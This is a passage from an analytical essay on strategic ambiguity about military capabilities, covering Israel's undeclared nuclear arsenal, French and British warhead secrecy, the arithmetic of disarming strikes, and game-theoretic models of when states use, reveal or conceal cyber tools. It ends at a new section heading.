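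Baliga and Sjöström's model assumes that inspectors never make mistakes and that they report publicly. The visitors to Dimona reported privately, and their reassuring findings were badly wrong. This suited Israel, because Prime Minister Levi Eshkol needed Washington to think that the country had no weapons programme and Cairo to fear that it did. President Johnson hoped to pass the findings to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. The National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* describes how strongly Eshkol objected, because he wanted to keep Nasser guessing. Publishing the findings would have reassured Nasser too, and an accurate public report would have caused a crisis with Washington.

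The visits failed only partly because of deception. After the last one, in July 1969, the Americans complained that Israel's restrictions had prevented a full examination. They also felt unable to ask pertinent questions because they believed their own government was not prepared to support a real inspection. Their complaint is among the documents in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006).

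### What it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons

From 1965, Israel repeatedly promised that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968, while negotiating the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel, the American official Paul Warnke asked Ambassador Yitzhak Rabin what the word meant. Warnke argued that a country introduced nuclear weapons once it had all the physical parts of one. Rabin replied, as a personal view, that it did so only by testing a weapon or officially acknowledging it (Burr and Cohen, 2014). They never agreed, and each government kept to its own interpretation in the letters that completed the sale.

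On Rabin's reading, Israel could build and own a finished bomb without breaking its promise, as long as it neither tested the bomb nor admitted having it.

After Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, his senior officials agreed that Israel should stop its weapons programme and sign the NPT, but disagreed about how hard to press. The Pentagon wanted to make demands from the start, while the State Department preferred to begin with persuasion. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, warned that without pressure the United States would find itself in "a conspiracy with Israel" and let Israel control matters that endangered American security.

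On 19 July Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, wrote to Nixon that public knowledge of Israel's weapons was "almost as dangerous as possession itself". If the weapons became public, he argued in passages quoted in Ynetnews' *Newly released documents show US attempts to halt Israeli nuclear weapons program*, the Soviet Union might promise the Arab states nuclear protection and tighten its hold on them, and the United States would be in greater danger of becoming involved. Ideally, Kissinger wanted to stop Israel from having the weapons. Failing that, he thought it might be enough to keep Israeli possession from becoming "an established international fact". In 2014 Burr and Cohen could not tell whether the memorandum had reached Nixon, but a State Department listing, the Office of the Historian's *The Rogers Plan*, records that he approved it.

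Nixon refused to use the Phantoms as leverage. Rabin gave no answers when Packard and a State Department colleague questioned him at the end of July, and proposed leaving the matter to the two countries' leaders. Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969. No written record of their conversation is available, so any account of what they agreed is partly guesswork. The National Security Archive infers from later papers that Meir promised "no test, no declaration, no visibility", and that the White House then stopped pressing Israel.

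Events over the following months fit that account. Rabin told Kissinger in February 1970 that Israel had no intention of signing the NPT, and cited the conversation between Nixon and Meir. The White House also ended the visits to Dimona, but it did not tell lower-level officials, and one of them was still trying to arrange another visit that June.

### What silence spared Israel and Washington

The understanding protected Israel from demands to accept the treaty and its inspections, and from the risk of losing American arms if it refused. It also gave Arab governments less reason to respond with weapons of their own, although the evidence for this is mostly Kissinger's prediction about the effects of publicity.

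The United States avoided having to choose between punishing an ally and openly accepting a new nuclear power. That choice would have been especially awkward in 1969, when it was still uncertain whether enough countries would ratify the NPT (Cohen and Burr 2006, *Israel crosses the threshold*). If the United States had publicly tolerated an Israeli bomb, it would have had trouble asking other countries to give up theirs.

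American officials also had to speak carefully to keep the arrangement going. Shortly after the 1973 war between Israel and its neighbours, Senator Mike Mansfield asked at a White House meeting whether Egypt and Israel could make nuclear weapons. Kissinger replied that Israel could make "small numbers", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New FRUS Volume Declassified After Four Year Review*, but he did not say what it already had.

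In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israeli nuclear weapons. The CIA was willing to say it believed Israel had already produced some, but State Department officials wanted to be much vaguer. They argued that if their statement leaked, it "would have the effect of fact" and cause political trouble in the Middle East and among America's allies. They worried that an official American statement would make it harder for Arab governments to keep acting as though they did not know about the weapons, not that it would tell those governments something new.

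Israel's silence worked because Nixon preferred it to a confrontation. American officials already believed that Israel had a bomb or could soon assemble one, and another president might have withheld the jets for that reason alone. Even a country that admits nothing cannot count on the same treatment if the most powerful government it deals with is hostile.

### South Africa and North Korea

South Africa planned how it would reveal its nuclear weapons. In July 1977 a Soviet satellite detected its nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and the government abandoned the site under international pressure. According to *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the government adopted a three-stage strategy the following year. The Center says that in the first stage the government would not acknowledge any weapons, while the Nuclear Museum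 says it would deny having them. If a serious threat arose, the government would privately tell another government, perhaps the United States, that it had them. If that brought no help, it would reveal them publicly, for instance with a nuclear test.

South African officials told the Institute for Science and International Security that using the bombs would have been like committing suicide. They wanted the weapons to bring Western governments to their aid if Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa launched an overwhelming attack, and one official called this a "strategy of uncertainty". Secrecy was useful mainly because South Africa could choose when to reveal the bombs and force Washington to act. The attack never came and the government never went past the first stage of the plan, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

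Israel had considered something similar in 1967, when it planned to detonate a nuclear device as a demonstration if its existence came into grave danger. Nobody outside Israel knew about the devices it had just assembled, so they could not deter anyone until Israel revealed them. After 1969, as foreign governments became surer that Israel was armed, it could expect some deterrence without a demonstration.

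North Korea briefly tried to convince others that it had nuclear weapons without anyone announcing it. The American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker visited its Yongbyon nuclear centre and described the trip to the US Senate in 2004. Hecker reports in *An Update on North Korean Nuclear Developments* that his hosts had said publicly they were strengthening their "deterrent", and seemed to have invited him because they worried that the Americans did not believe it. Baliga and Sjöström quote a vice minister who wanted Hecker to be convinced but was nervous about him saying so in Washington. The government abandoned this ambiguity in February 2005, when it announced that it had made nuclear weapons, and it tested one in October 2006.

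### Whether undeclared weapons deterred attacks

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, six years after Israel had assembled its first nuclear devices. If those weapons were meant to prevent an attack by Israel's neighbours, they failed. But the attackers aimed at the Sinai peninsula and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967, and did not try to conquer Israel itself. Fear of nuclear weapons might explain that restraint, but so might the limits of their armies, since Egyptian troops who advanced too far into Sinai would have left the protection of their anti-aircraft missiles.

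The Gulf War of 1991 is just as hard to interpret. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, so its government evidently did not expect every attack to bring nuclear retaliation. All the missiles carried conventional warheads, although Iraq had chemical weapons. Saddam Hussein may have feared an Israeli nuclear response to a chemical attack. He also had reason to fear the United States, which already had a large army in the region, and his technicians may have doubted that chemical warheads would work properly on those missiles.

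In both wars, the attacker avoided the kind of attack most likely to provoke nuclear retaliation, as one would expect if Israel's weapons deterred the worst attacks and little else. Openly declared weapons may not deter any more than that. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain, which openly had nuclear weapons. A limited attack on a state with an undeclared arsenal therefore does not show that declaring the arsenal would have prevented the attack.

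Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter?*, statistically compared how well different nuclear postures deterred armed conflict. He classified regional nuclear powers, those other than the superpowers, by their posture, meaning what forces they have and how they plan to use them. Earlier studies had recorded only whether each state had nuclear weapons, and he objected that this treats a state with a few unassembled bombs like one that is ready to use hundreds.

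His classification has three postures. A state with a catalytic posture hopes that the prospect of its using or revealing nuclear weapons will make a stronger ally step in, as South Africa did. With assured retaliation, a state prepares to survive a nuclear attack and strike back. With asymmetric escalation, it threatens to use nuclear weapons early against a conventional invasion.

Narang found that asymmetric escalation deterred conventional attacks, and that a catalytic posture gave no comparable protection. In a review of the book in which Narang developed this argument, Shaw credits him with demolishing the common assumption that merely having a nuclear weapon is enough to deter. In an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of the book, Narang worried that his results could encourage states to adopt asymmetric escalation, even though it makes accidental or unintended nuclear use more likely.

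The result counts against opacity, since catalytic postures usually rest on undeclared weapons. But only a few countries have had such a posture (Israel, South Africa and Pakistan are the usual examples), so counting each of their disputes as a separate case overstates the evidence. Their choice of posture was also not random, because a country is likely to seek a powerful protector when it already faces dangerous neighbours, and such a country would probably suffer more attacks than others whatever its posture.

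A state with undeclared nuclear weapons does not necessarily have a catalytic posture. *Posturing for Peace?* (Narang, 2010) describes India as having an assured retaliation posture both before and after 1998, although India did not openly become a nuclear-armed state until that year. The article uses Pakistan to isolate the effect of posture, because Pakistan moved from a catalytic posture to asymmetric escalation in 1998 while India's posture stayed the same. But both countries also tested nuclear weapons that year, so Pakistan declared its weapons at about the same time as it changed its plans for using them, and it is difficult to separate the effects of the two changes.

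To gain the protection that Narang attributes to asymmetric escalation, Israel would have to both announce its weapons and make a threat of early nuclear use believable, probably by deploying weapons where others could see them. His findings therefore do not imply that an announcement alone would deter more attacks. They also concern conventional conflict in general, and are weaker evidence about attempts to destroy a country, which are rare but worry Israel most.

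### The case for ending Israel's silence

Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons can still be useful even though few people doubt they exist, because it spares other governments from having to react to them. The most obvious argument for openness is that Israel seems to bear the burdens of secrecy for little benefit if its silence fools nobody, but silence never had to fool governments to have this effect. An announcement would also be difficult to take back, and Israel's neighbours would have to respond quickly to something they have managed to live with for decades.

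A better argument against opacity is that it weakens accountability. Officials who cannot acknowledge an arsenal cannot publicly explain its safety, its cost or who may order its use. In the United States, the White House did not tell its own officials about the end of the Dimona visits, and the State Department withheld from Congress what American intelligence believed. A government could disclose enough to permit public debate without revealing designs or locations, but it could hardly do so without acknowledging that the weapons exist.

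Israel's secrecy also harms efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because American governments have asked other countries to accept inspections while declining to discuss Israel's arsenal. Openness would not remove this inconsistency and might make it worse. Washington would have to say whether it accepted Israel as a nuclear power, and any country that wanted to copy Israel could cite the answer. But countries can also copy the secrecy. Cohen and Burr suggested in February 2025 that Iran might be following Israel's path of the 1960s by moving close to a bomb without testing one.

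They wrote that no American president since the 1969 understanding had acknowledged it or the Israeli bomb, or pressed Israel to sign the NPT. Both governments still preferred to ignore the issue. Since they wrote, the wars with Iran have probably made an announcement less attractive, because it would give Iran's leaders an easy argument for having nuclear weapons of their own. The wars have also made the double standard more obvious. Even if the case for accountability is strong, it seems unlikely that either government would change the policy now.

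### Known arsenals of unstated size

Britain and France openly have nuclear weapons, so they are ambiguous only about how many. In 2021, Britain extended its deliberate ambiguity to warhead numbers and raised the ceiling on its stockpile to 260. Rivals therefore still know the official upper limit on the British arsenal, though they no longer get detailed figures.

France's stockpile fell from more than 540 warheads under President Mitterrand to about 290, and for nearly two decades French presidents gave 300 as the limit. President Macron ended the publication of figures on 2 March 2026, in a speech at the Île-Longue submarine base. Flatoff (2026) reports in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* that he also ordered an increase. He set no new ceiling, so France's rivals know that the stockpile is growing but not by how much.

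CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* explains France's silence about the size of its arsenal as an attempt to restore a "fear factor" and make an adversary's calculations less certain. Missile defence is part of the background. France says that it needs enough weapons to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker, and it may need more warheads as others improve their defences. A rival that could intercept 100 warheads might hope to escape damage if it knew that France could launch at most 90, but it could not rely on that hope if the number might be 150. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) similarly describes the decision as bringing uncertainty back into French deterrence.

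Macron also wanted to reassure European allies, and secrecy serves that purpose less well. According to CSIS, the existing 290 warheads might have been enough to deter France's adversaries, but allies accustomed to American nuclear protection wanted to see an increase. Macron has told them the arsenal will grow, but not by how much. France could tell them the number privately, but it would be harder to keep secret with each additional government that knows it.

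China has never published the size of its arsenal. Its officials say only that they keep their nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. Chinese scholars have defended this practice mainly as a way to protect a small force. If an enemy with more and better missiles knew how many launchers China had, it would know how many it needed to find and could tell when it had found them all. On this view, transparency is easier for the stronger side, and a weaker country that was equally open would give up part of its defence.

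This argument made most sense when China's arsenal was small. According to CSIS, China is rapidly expanding its nuclear forces to catch up with the United States. As those forces grow, more of them would survive an attack even if the attacker knew the total, and China's silence increasingly hides its growth rather than its weakness.

### How one possible launcher can spoil a disarming strike

A disarming strike aims to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Suppose an attacker has located ten launchers and has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. If there is also a 20 percent chance that the enemy has an eleventh launcher, which the attacker has not located and so cannot hit, the chance of complete success falls to 80 percent of that, or about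 48 percent.

The eleventh launcher need not exist. The target gets this benefit merely because the attacker cannot rule it out. Better weapons do not solve the attacker's problem either, as the following figures show:

| Chance of destroying each located launcher | Chance of destroying all ten | Chance of complete success if there may be an eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 48% |
| 99.75% (two independent shots at 95% each) | 98% | 78% |
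| 100% | 100% | 80% |

The attacker cannot raise its chance of success above 80 percent, however accurate its missiles become, without finding out whether the target has another launcher. That requires better intelligence, which the target can try to deny it.

Doubt about an eleventh launcher is most useful against an enemy that would otherwise be almost certain to succeed. With a 60 percent chance of success, an attack is worthwhile only if the loss from failure would be less than about 1.5 times the gain from success. If the possible eleventh launcher reduces that chance to 48 percent, the limit falls to about 0.9 times. Few governments would regard nuclear retaliation as such a small loss, so most would hold back in either case. With two shots at each launcher, the attacker could accept a loss of up to about 39 times its gain if it knew there were only ten, but only about 3.5 times if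 there might be another.

A state with only ten launchers would lose this protection by publishing the number. A state with eleven would seem to gain by publishing, provided it could keep the location of the last one secret, because an attacker who believed the figure would know that it could not destroy them all. This is the problem Sobel identified, in which the strong reveal their strength, which makes silence look like weakness. It is less serious here because the number is difficult to prove. A state with ten launchers could also announce that it had eleven, so inspectors would have to see the eleventh to confirm that it exists, and the state would have to trust that they could not help an attacker find it again.

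### The case for publishing numbers

A large nuclear power has much less to lose by publishing numbers. If the attacker in the example had to destroy 400 launchers instead of ten, its chance of destroying them all with one shot each would be about one in a billion. The possibility of one more launcher would hardly change its chances. Submarines have a similar effect even in small forces. An attacker that cannot find a French or British submarine at sea cannot destroy its missiles, even if it knows how many warheads the country has. For these countries, the better reason to hide the total is uncertainty about getting through missile defences.

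The United States has disclosed the size of its stockpile in some years and withheld it in others. In 2010 the Obama administration disclosed that the country had 5,113 warheads, and argued that greater openness would help nonproliferation efforts and make further reductions easier to negotiate. The first Trump administration later stopped the disclosures. The Biden administration resumed them in 2021, and in July 2024 it reported 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. These totals excluded retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, and publishing them did not help an attacker locate American submarines.

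Publishing a total also gives other countries a baseline. If a government reports 300 warheads one year and 280 the next, outsiders can at least ask for evidence that it has dismantled 20. Without figures, they cannot tell whether the arsenal has shrunk or only the government's statements have changed. Non-nuclear members of the NPT have a particular interest in these figures, because the treaty commits the nuclear powers among its members to pursue disarmament.

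A published figure is only a claim unless somebody checks it. A rival may discount it, as Fearon's theory would predict, and prepare for a larger arsenal. But governments that publish figures over many years risk being contradicted by defectors, intelligence leaks and later disclosures, so their figures are more credible than a boast made during a crisis.

Independent estimates also weaken the case for secrecy. Flatoff notes that the Federation of American Scientists put the French arsenal at about 290 warheads and the British one at 225. Outsiders were still estimating the size of Britain's arsenal five years after it stopped publishing details. Such estimates will probably become harder to make as Britain and France add warheads without saying how many. The uncertainty Macron wants may therefore take years to develop, while his announcement gave rivals an immediate reason to start preparing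 for a larger French arsenal.

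## Why cyber and other secret capabilities lose value when shown

Some capabilities may stop working once an enemy learns about them, because the enemy can then take countermeasures. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these clandestine capabilities. For example, the United States has reportedly tried to disable North Korean missiles before launch through cyber and electronic means, and those methods rely on weaknesses that North Korea could fix if it understood them. French warheads, by contrast, would work just as well if rivals knew how many there were.

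A capability cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. But if a government merely announces that it can switch off a rival's missiles, the rival has little reason to believe it, as with the costless announcements in Fearon's model. If the government proves the claim, the rival can start looking for a remedy, and the capability may soon be useless for both deterrence and war. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage". This distinction is sensible, but it does not settle which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

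Secrecy also has drawbacks for the side that keeps it. Green and Long write that even in classified war games, many players lack access to some relevant secret programmes and have to trust that the systems exist and will work. One American wargamer called such systems "magic pixie dust". Commanders who have never planned around a weapon are likely to use it badly. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon may underperform in battle if nobody has been able to practise with it under realistic conditions.

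Cyber tools are the clearest case of a capability that depends on secrecy. Many exploit a flaw in the target's software, which the software's maker can usually repair once it knows about it. The repair protects everyone who installs it. By contrast, a country that learns about a new tank still has to build something that can stop it.

### When to use a tool that may work only once

Using a cyber tool can also reveal it, so the holder has to decide when that is worth the risk. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) describe each tool by two probabilities. Persistence is the chance that a tool will still work in a year if the holder doesn't use it, and stealth is the chance that it will if the holder uses it now.

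In their example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. The holder sees this year's stakes but not next year's, and values a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain today. It chooses a threshold and uses the tool whenever the stakes reach it. A higher threshold means using the tool less often for small gains, but it raises the risk of losing the tool before a good occasion arrives.

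Suppose persistence is 80 percent, stealth is 40 percent and the threshold is 3. The holder then uses the tool in four years out of six, for an average gain of 4.5. If V is the tool's total value, a year in which the holder uses it is worth 4.5 plus 0.36V (90 percent of 40 percent of V), and a year in which it waits is worth 0.72V. Weighting these by four-sixths and two-sixths gives V = 3 + 0.48V, so V is about 5.77. No other threshold does better. The best threshold changes with the characteristics of the tool:

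| Persistence | Stealth | Lowest stakes worth using the tool for |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1 |
| 80% | 40% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 4 |
| 80% | 70% | 1 |

A tool that will soon stop working anyway is worth using at once, and so is one that will probably survive use. Waiting makes sense when a tool would last a long time unused but probably not survive its first use, or when a few occasions matter far more than the rest. If the six possible stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the tool in the second row would be worth saving until the stakes were at least 8, the fourth-lowest value rather than the third-lowest.

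The same arithmetic gives the value lost by showing a tool in order to deter, although Axelrod and Iliev do not apply it that way. If the stakes this year are only 1, the holder of the tool in the second row would normally wait, which is worth 0.72 times 5.77, or about 4.15. If the holder instead proves to its rival that the tool works, and the rival repairs the flaw, the holder loses all of that value. To make up for the loss, the deterrence would have to be worth nearly as much as an average use of the tool, and it would have to last after the rival had repaired the flaw.

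Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, fits the model well. It relied on four previously unknown software flaws, and the discovery of any one of them could have spoiled it, so Axelrod and Iliev think its persistence was low. It was stealthy enough to escape detection for 17 months. The model favours using such a tool early, and the attackers apparently did.

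China used a capability too soon when it halted rare-earth exports in September 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. China supplied 97 percent of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and China lost its ability to apply the same pressure again. China's share of the market had never been secret, but the halt prompted other countries to act on it.

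The persistence of a real tool is hard to estimate. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years, which would put persistence close to 100 percent. Those figures are more than a decade old, and anything that helps people find flaws faster lowers persistence and makes early use more attractive. Axelrod and Iliev also warn potential targets not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks they see when little is at stake, because a rival may be saving its best tools.

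### When states reveal secret capabilities

Scholars have generally thought that states have little reason to signal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020) argue that a long peacetime rivalry can give them one. A state that expects to fight next month wants every advantage in battle, whereas one that expects decades of competition also wants to discourage its rival and keep its allies. As Holmes puts the argument, people tend to side with likely winners, so looking like one can be worth losing some military advantage.

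According to Green and Long, whether a state reveals or conceals a capability depends on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond. A state loses less by revealing a capability if it could replace it with another method, or if the adversary would be slow to find a countermeasure or might fail to find one. They therefore expect states to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated and the adversary's response is uncertain, and to conceal it when it is irreplaceable and easy to counter.

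Their 2017 essay gives an example of each. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American programme of the early 1980s that was supposed to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those controlling nuclear forces. The United States kept the programme secret because it had nothing to replace it and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, by contrast, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were useful but hardly unique. Changing the communications would have been expensive, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist the change.

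The main evidence in the 2020 article is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. During the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking them, but hid this for fear that the Soviet Union would make them quieter. After a spy ring told Moscow, the Soviet Union responded much as Washington had feared, and the United States took years to recover even part of what it had lost. Later in the Cold War, Soviet submarines could stay in protected waters near home because their missiles had enough range. Holmes recounts how both governments had to periodically reconsider what to hide. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* argues that American success against submarines and mobile missiles was much greater than most analysts believed. If so, secrecy misled outside experts as well as Moscow.

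The submarine case shows plainly what a state can lose when a capability is exposed, and it is more useful than most because outsiders eventually learned what each side had been hiding. It is weaker as a test of the theory because it concerns one rivalry, and because historians can study only secrets that have since been revealed, not those that governments still keep. The two criteria can also conflict. For instance, when a capability is unique but almost impossible to counter, it is less obvious what a government should do.

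*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between Green and Long and two critics, discusses the risk that technology will spread. A rival that learns what is possible may copy a capability as well as defend against it. Green and Long's second criterion can cover this copying, since it is one way for the rival to respond. It is harder to account for third countries, which may learn from the same disclosure and act on it much faster than the rival. A disclosure that seems to do little harm in a contest between two countries could therefore do much more once others are involved.

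### Hiding strength to keep surprise

Before entering the Korean War, China hid its strength even though it apparently wanted to deter the United States. In the autumn of 1950, the American government was deciding whether to send its forces into North Korea, and China warned against it. But *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) recounts that China took none of the visible steps that would have made its warnings credible. It did not mobilise its economy or prepare Beijing for air raids, and it sent messages through a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted.

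Chinese troops marched into Korea along mountain roads, under orders to stand motionless whenever an aircraft appeared. Officers could shoot any man who disobeyed. In late November, American commanders thought they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers". China had actually moved more than 300,000 soldiers into the country, and they defeated the offensive that General Douglas MacArthur launched on 24 November.

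The strategist Thomas Schelling found China's secret entry into the Korean War hard to explain, because openly sending a large force might have persuaded the Americans to stop. Slantchev's answer is that China could not show its army without endangering it. American aircraft might have destroyed troops they could see, and the United States might have sent larger forces if it had known about the Chinese troops. China therefore had reason to look strong while it might still deter the Americans, but to look weak if war was coming anyway.

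In Slantchev's model, one country demands a share of a disputed prize and its opponent accepts or fights. The opponent does not know whether the first country is weak or strong, but learns something from the size of the demand. If it decides to fight, it can spend resources to prepare more thoroughly.

Suppose, with numbers that are not Slantchev's, that the prize is worth 100, a war reduces each side's payoff by 10, and extra preparation reduces the opponent's payoff by 12.5. A strong country wins 80 percent of wars against an unprepared opponent and 60 percent against a prepared one. For a weak country, the figures are 20 percent and 10 percent. The opponent initially sees a 50 percent chance that the country is strong, and finds preparation worthwhile only if that chance is above 25 percent.

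In equilibrium, a weak country always demands 45. A strong country demands 82.5 two-thirds of the time and 45 the rest of the time. The opponent refuses a demand of 82.5 about 92 percent of the time and prepares for war when it refuses. It refuses a demand of 45 less often, say 30 percent of the time, and does not prepare, because that demand lowers the chance that it faces a strong country to 25 percent.

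Both demands are worth 52.5 on average to the strong country. If the opponent accepts the smaller demand, the strong country gets only 45, less than the 50 it could expect from fighting a prepared opponent. It still makes the smaller demand because the opponent may refuse and go to war unprepared, which is worth 70 to the strong country.

Slantchev finds that countries feign weakness less often as surprise becomes more valuable, because the opponent also sees the danger and prepares on less suspicion. If the strong country in the example won 90 percent of wars against an unprepared opponent instead of 80 percent, it would feign weakness only one time in seven.

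In Sobel's example, strong countries show their weapons, so opponents take silence as a sign of weakness. Here some strong countries also hide their strength, so an opponent cannot safely conclude that a country making small demands is weak. But feigning weakness is a poor way to deter, since it works by making the opponent too confident. A state that does it accepts a higher risk of war in order to do better if war comes.

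How well the model explains 1950 depends on what China wanted. Some historians think its leaders were eager to fight, in which case they had an ordinary military reason to hide their army. Slantchev disputes that reading. The Americans were also less complacent than the story suggests. Ovodenko (2007), in *(Mis)interpreting Threats*, finds that even officials who doubted China would intervene grew more worried as threats and intelligence came in. Still, they were not worried enough to stop the advance.

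### What governments leave unsaid about cyber operations

A government can admit to having military cyber units without revealing which tools they hold, which foreign networks they have entered or which past intrusions were theirs. Describing a tool would help the target repair the flaw it exploits, and admitting to access would prompt the target's engineers to look for it. Admitting responsibility for a past operation may give the engineers little new information, but it puts pressure on the victim's government to retaliate. Silence about responsibility therefore resembles Israel's silence about its nuclear weapons, which helps other governments avoid a confrontation they don't want.

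For these reasons, official statements about cyber operations have often been uninformative. Axelrod and Iliev note that countries deny espionage so routinely that the denials have become a "polite fiction". The American government classified its 2012 directive on cyber operations as top secret, and the public learned its contents only because Edward Snowden leaked it. According to reports at the time, the United States was also the biggest buyer of secret software flaws, in a market where most buyers and sellers preferred to keep their dealings secret.

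A meeting in Geneva in December 2024 shows how a government can hint at a cyber capability without admitting to it. American officials had accused China of breaking into the networks of ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure, in a campaign security researchers call Volt Typhoon. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, indicated there that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure*. Neither he nor his colleagues directly said China was responsible.

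Most of the Americans present still took this as a tacit admission. The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* explains that it startled them because Chinese officials had previously blamed a criminal group or accused the United States in turn. Wang was reportedly responding to an American suggestion that such intrusions could count as an act of war. In the account relayed by The Blaze's *Chinese official avows Beijing is behind cyberattacks on US*, the Americans thought the remarks were meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan.

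If the Americans understood him correctly, Wang was indicating China's motive for the intrusions and warning that defending Taiwan could bring trouble in the United States. A private hint could convey this without forcing either government to respond in public. It also revealed little, because the Americans had already found some of the intrusions and Wang did not need to say where any others were.

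Wang's remarks could not show how much access China still had, how much damage it could do or whether Beijing would order an attack. China could also still deny everything, which made the threat safer to make but weaker. The public evidence for the meeting comes from unnamed American officials giving their interpretation of his ambiguous words, and they may have heard a clearer message than he intended.

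Exposure did not end the campaign. The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) treats the intrusions as a demonstration of what Chinese hackers can do, and Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, describes the hackers as still establishing themselves in American power grids, water plants and transport systems. This fits Green and Long's second criterion. A software flaw may be easy to repair, but thousands of separate utilities can be slow to find and remove intruders. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 percent of published flaws remained unrepaired after a month. The rule that cyber capabilities lose their value when shown is therefore strongest for a single tool aimed at an alert target, and weaker for broad access to many careless ones.

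### Showing part of a capability

A state can sometimes show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes suggests that a navy might prove it can hit ships at long range without revealing the technical details of the missile and its sensors. Green and Long think the United States did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union learn that the technology worked, and apparently fed it false information about the details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth, but this may have been as much because stealth was hard to counter as because the deception worked.

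In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) proposes that the United States should plan such revelations instead of leaving them to bureaucratic habit. Most weapons programmes are public from the start, while classified ones stay hidden to delay the enemy's response. Under selective disclosure, a government reveals a capability because it wants a response. A short version of the argument in War on the Rocks points out that American investment in bombers during the Cold War exploited the Soviet military's emphasis on air defence. A countermeasure may be welcome if it diverts the rival's money from something more dangerous.

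Mahnken would have officials ask how much the rival cares about a capability and how its bureaucracy is likely to react before they reveal it. They should also ask how quickly and easily the rival could counter it, and how soon their own side could move on to something better. These questions are harder to answer than Green and Long's because they require a good understanding of the rival's institutions. Mahnken concedes that the United States knows less about China and Russia today than it did about the Soviet Union late in the Cold War.

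Mahnken suggests showing off obsolete projects so that rivals waste money on them. By the arithmetic of the cyber example, a holder would lose only about 0.33 in value by revealing a tool with 10 percent persistence, compared with 4.15 for the longer-lasting one. The rival would then be safe from that tool, but might reasonably suspect that the holder had better ones.

He also suggests hinting at capabilities that may not exist. This is closer to bluffing than to ambiguity, and a state that does it has to be careful, because rivals could stop believing its genuine disclosures. Mahnken advises scepticism about Chinese and Russian weapons that seem "too good to be true", and those governments can be as sceptical about American ones.

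In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (CSIS, December 2024), Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu use historical cases and a formal model of bargaining to study when a state should reveal a secret capability during a crisis. They give a good reason for not relying on history alone: most states conceal or exaggerate their power and so leave an uneven record.

The CSIS study finds that a state may reveal a capability instead of taking military action, to make a dangerous confrontation less risky, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. In Slantchev's model, a strong country has the opposite incentive, since hiding its strength helps it fight better. The findings are compatible if the states in the CSIS study mainly want to avoid or limit fighting, while Slantchev's strong country is willing to fight when it would gain more than from a poor settlement. But if states also reveal secrets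 because they are losing, a rival may take a sudden demonstration as a sign of trouble and press harder. A formal model can show that each of these responses is reasonable under some conditions, but not how often those conditions occur.

### Why an inspection can destroy what it measures

Inspectors can count warheads without making them less destructive. To verify a cyber tool, they would have to learn which flaw it exploits or watch it work against a realistic copy of the target, and anyone who knows the flaw can arrange for its repair. Other inspections can also expose secrets, but this one exposes the capability being inspected. This is true whether a person or an AI system found the flaw.

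A neutral inspector might promise to keep the details from the rival, but the holder would still have to allow for leaks. In the earlier example, using the tool would reduce its chance of surviving the year from 80 to 40 percent. An inspection that did the same would reduce the tool's value by about 2.08, which is more than a third. If the rival's own experts took part, the tool might not survive at all.

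Inspectors could confirm only that a capability exists, for instance that a state can track its rival's submarines, without explaining how it works. That would protect the method for a while, but the rival would learn that its submarines needed to be quieter. In the 1960s, the United States wanted to keep the Soviet Union from learning this.

Even complete access to the tools a state declares would not prove that it has no others. A cyber tool needs no silo or factory that a satellite might find, so a state could show inspectors ten tools and keep an eleventh on a computer they never see. Its rival would then repair the flaws those ten tools exploit, making most of them useless to the state, but would still have to worry about the eleventh.

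## How ambiguity leads to mistaken attacks and extra arming

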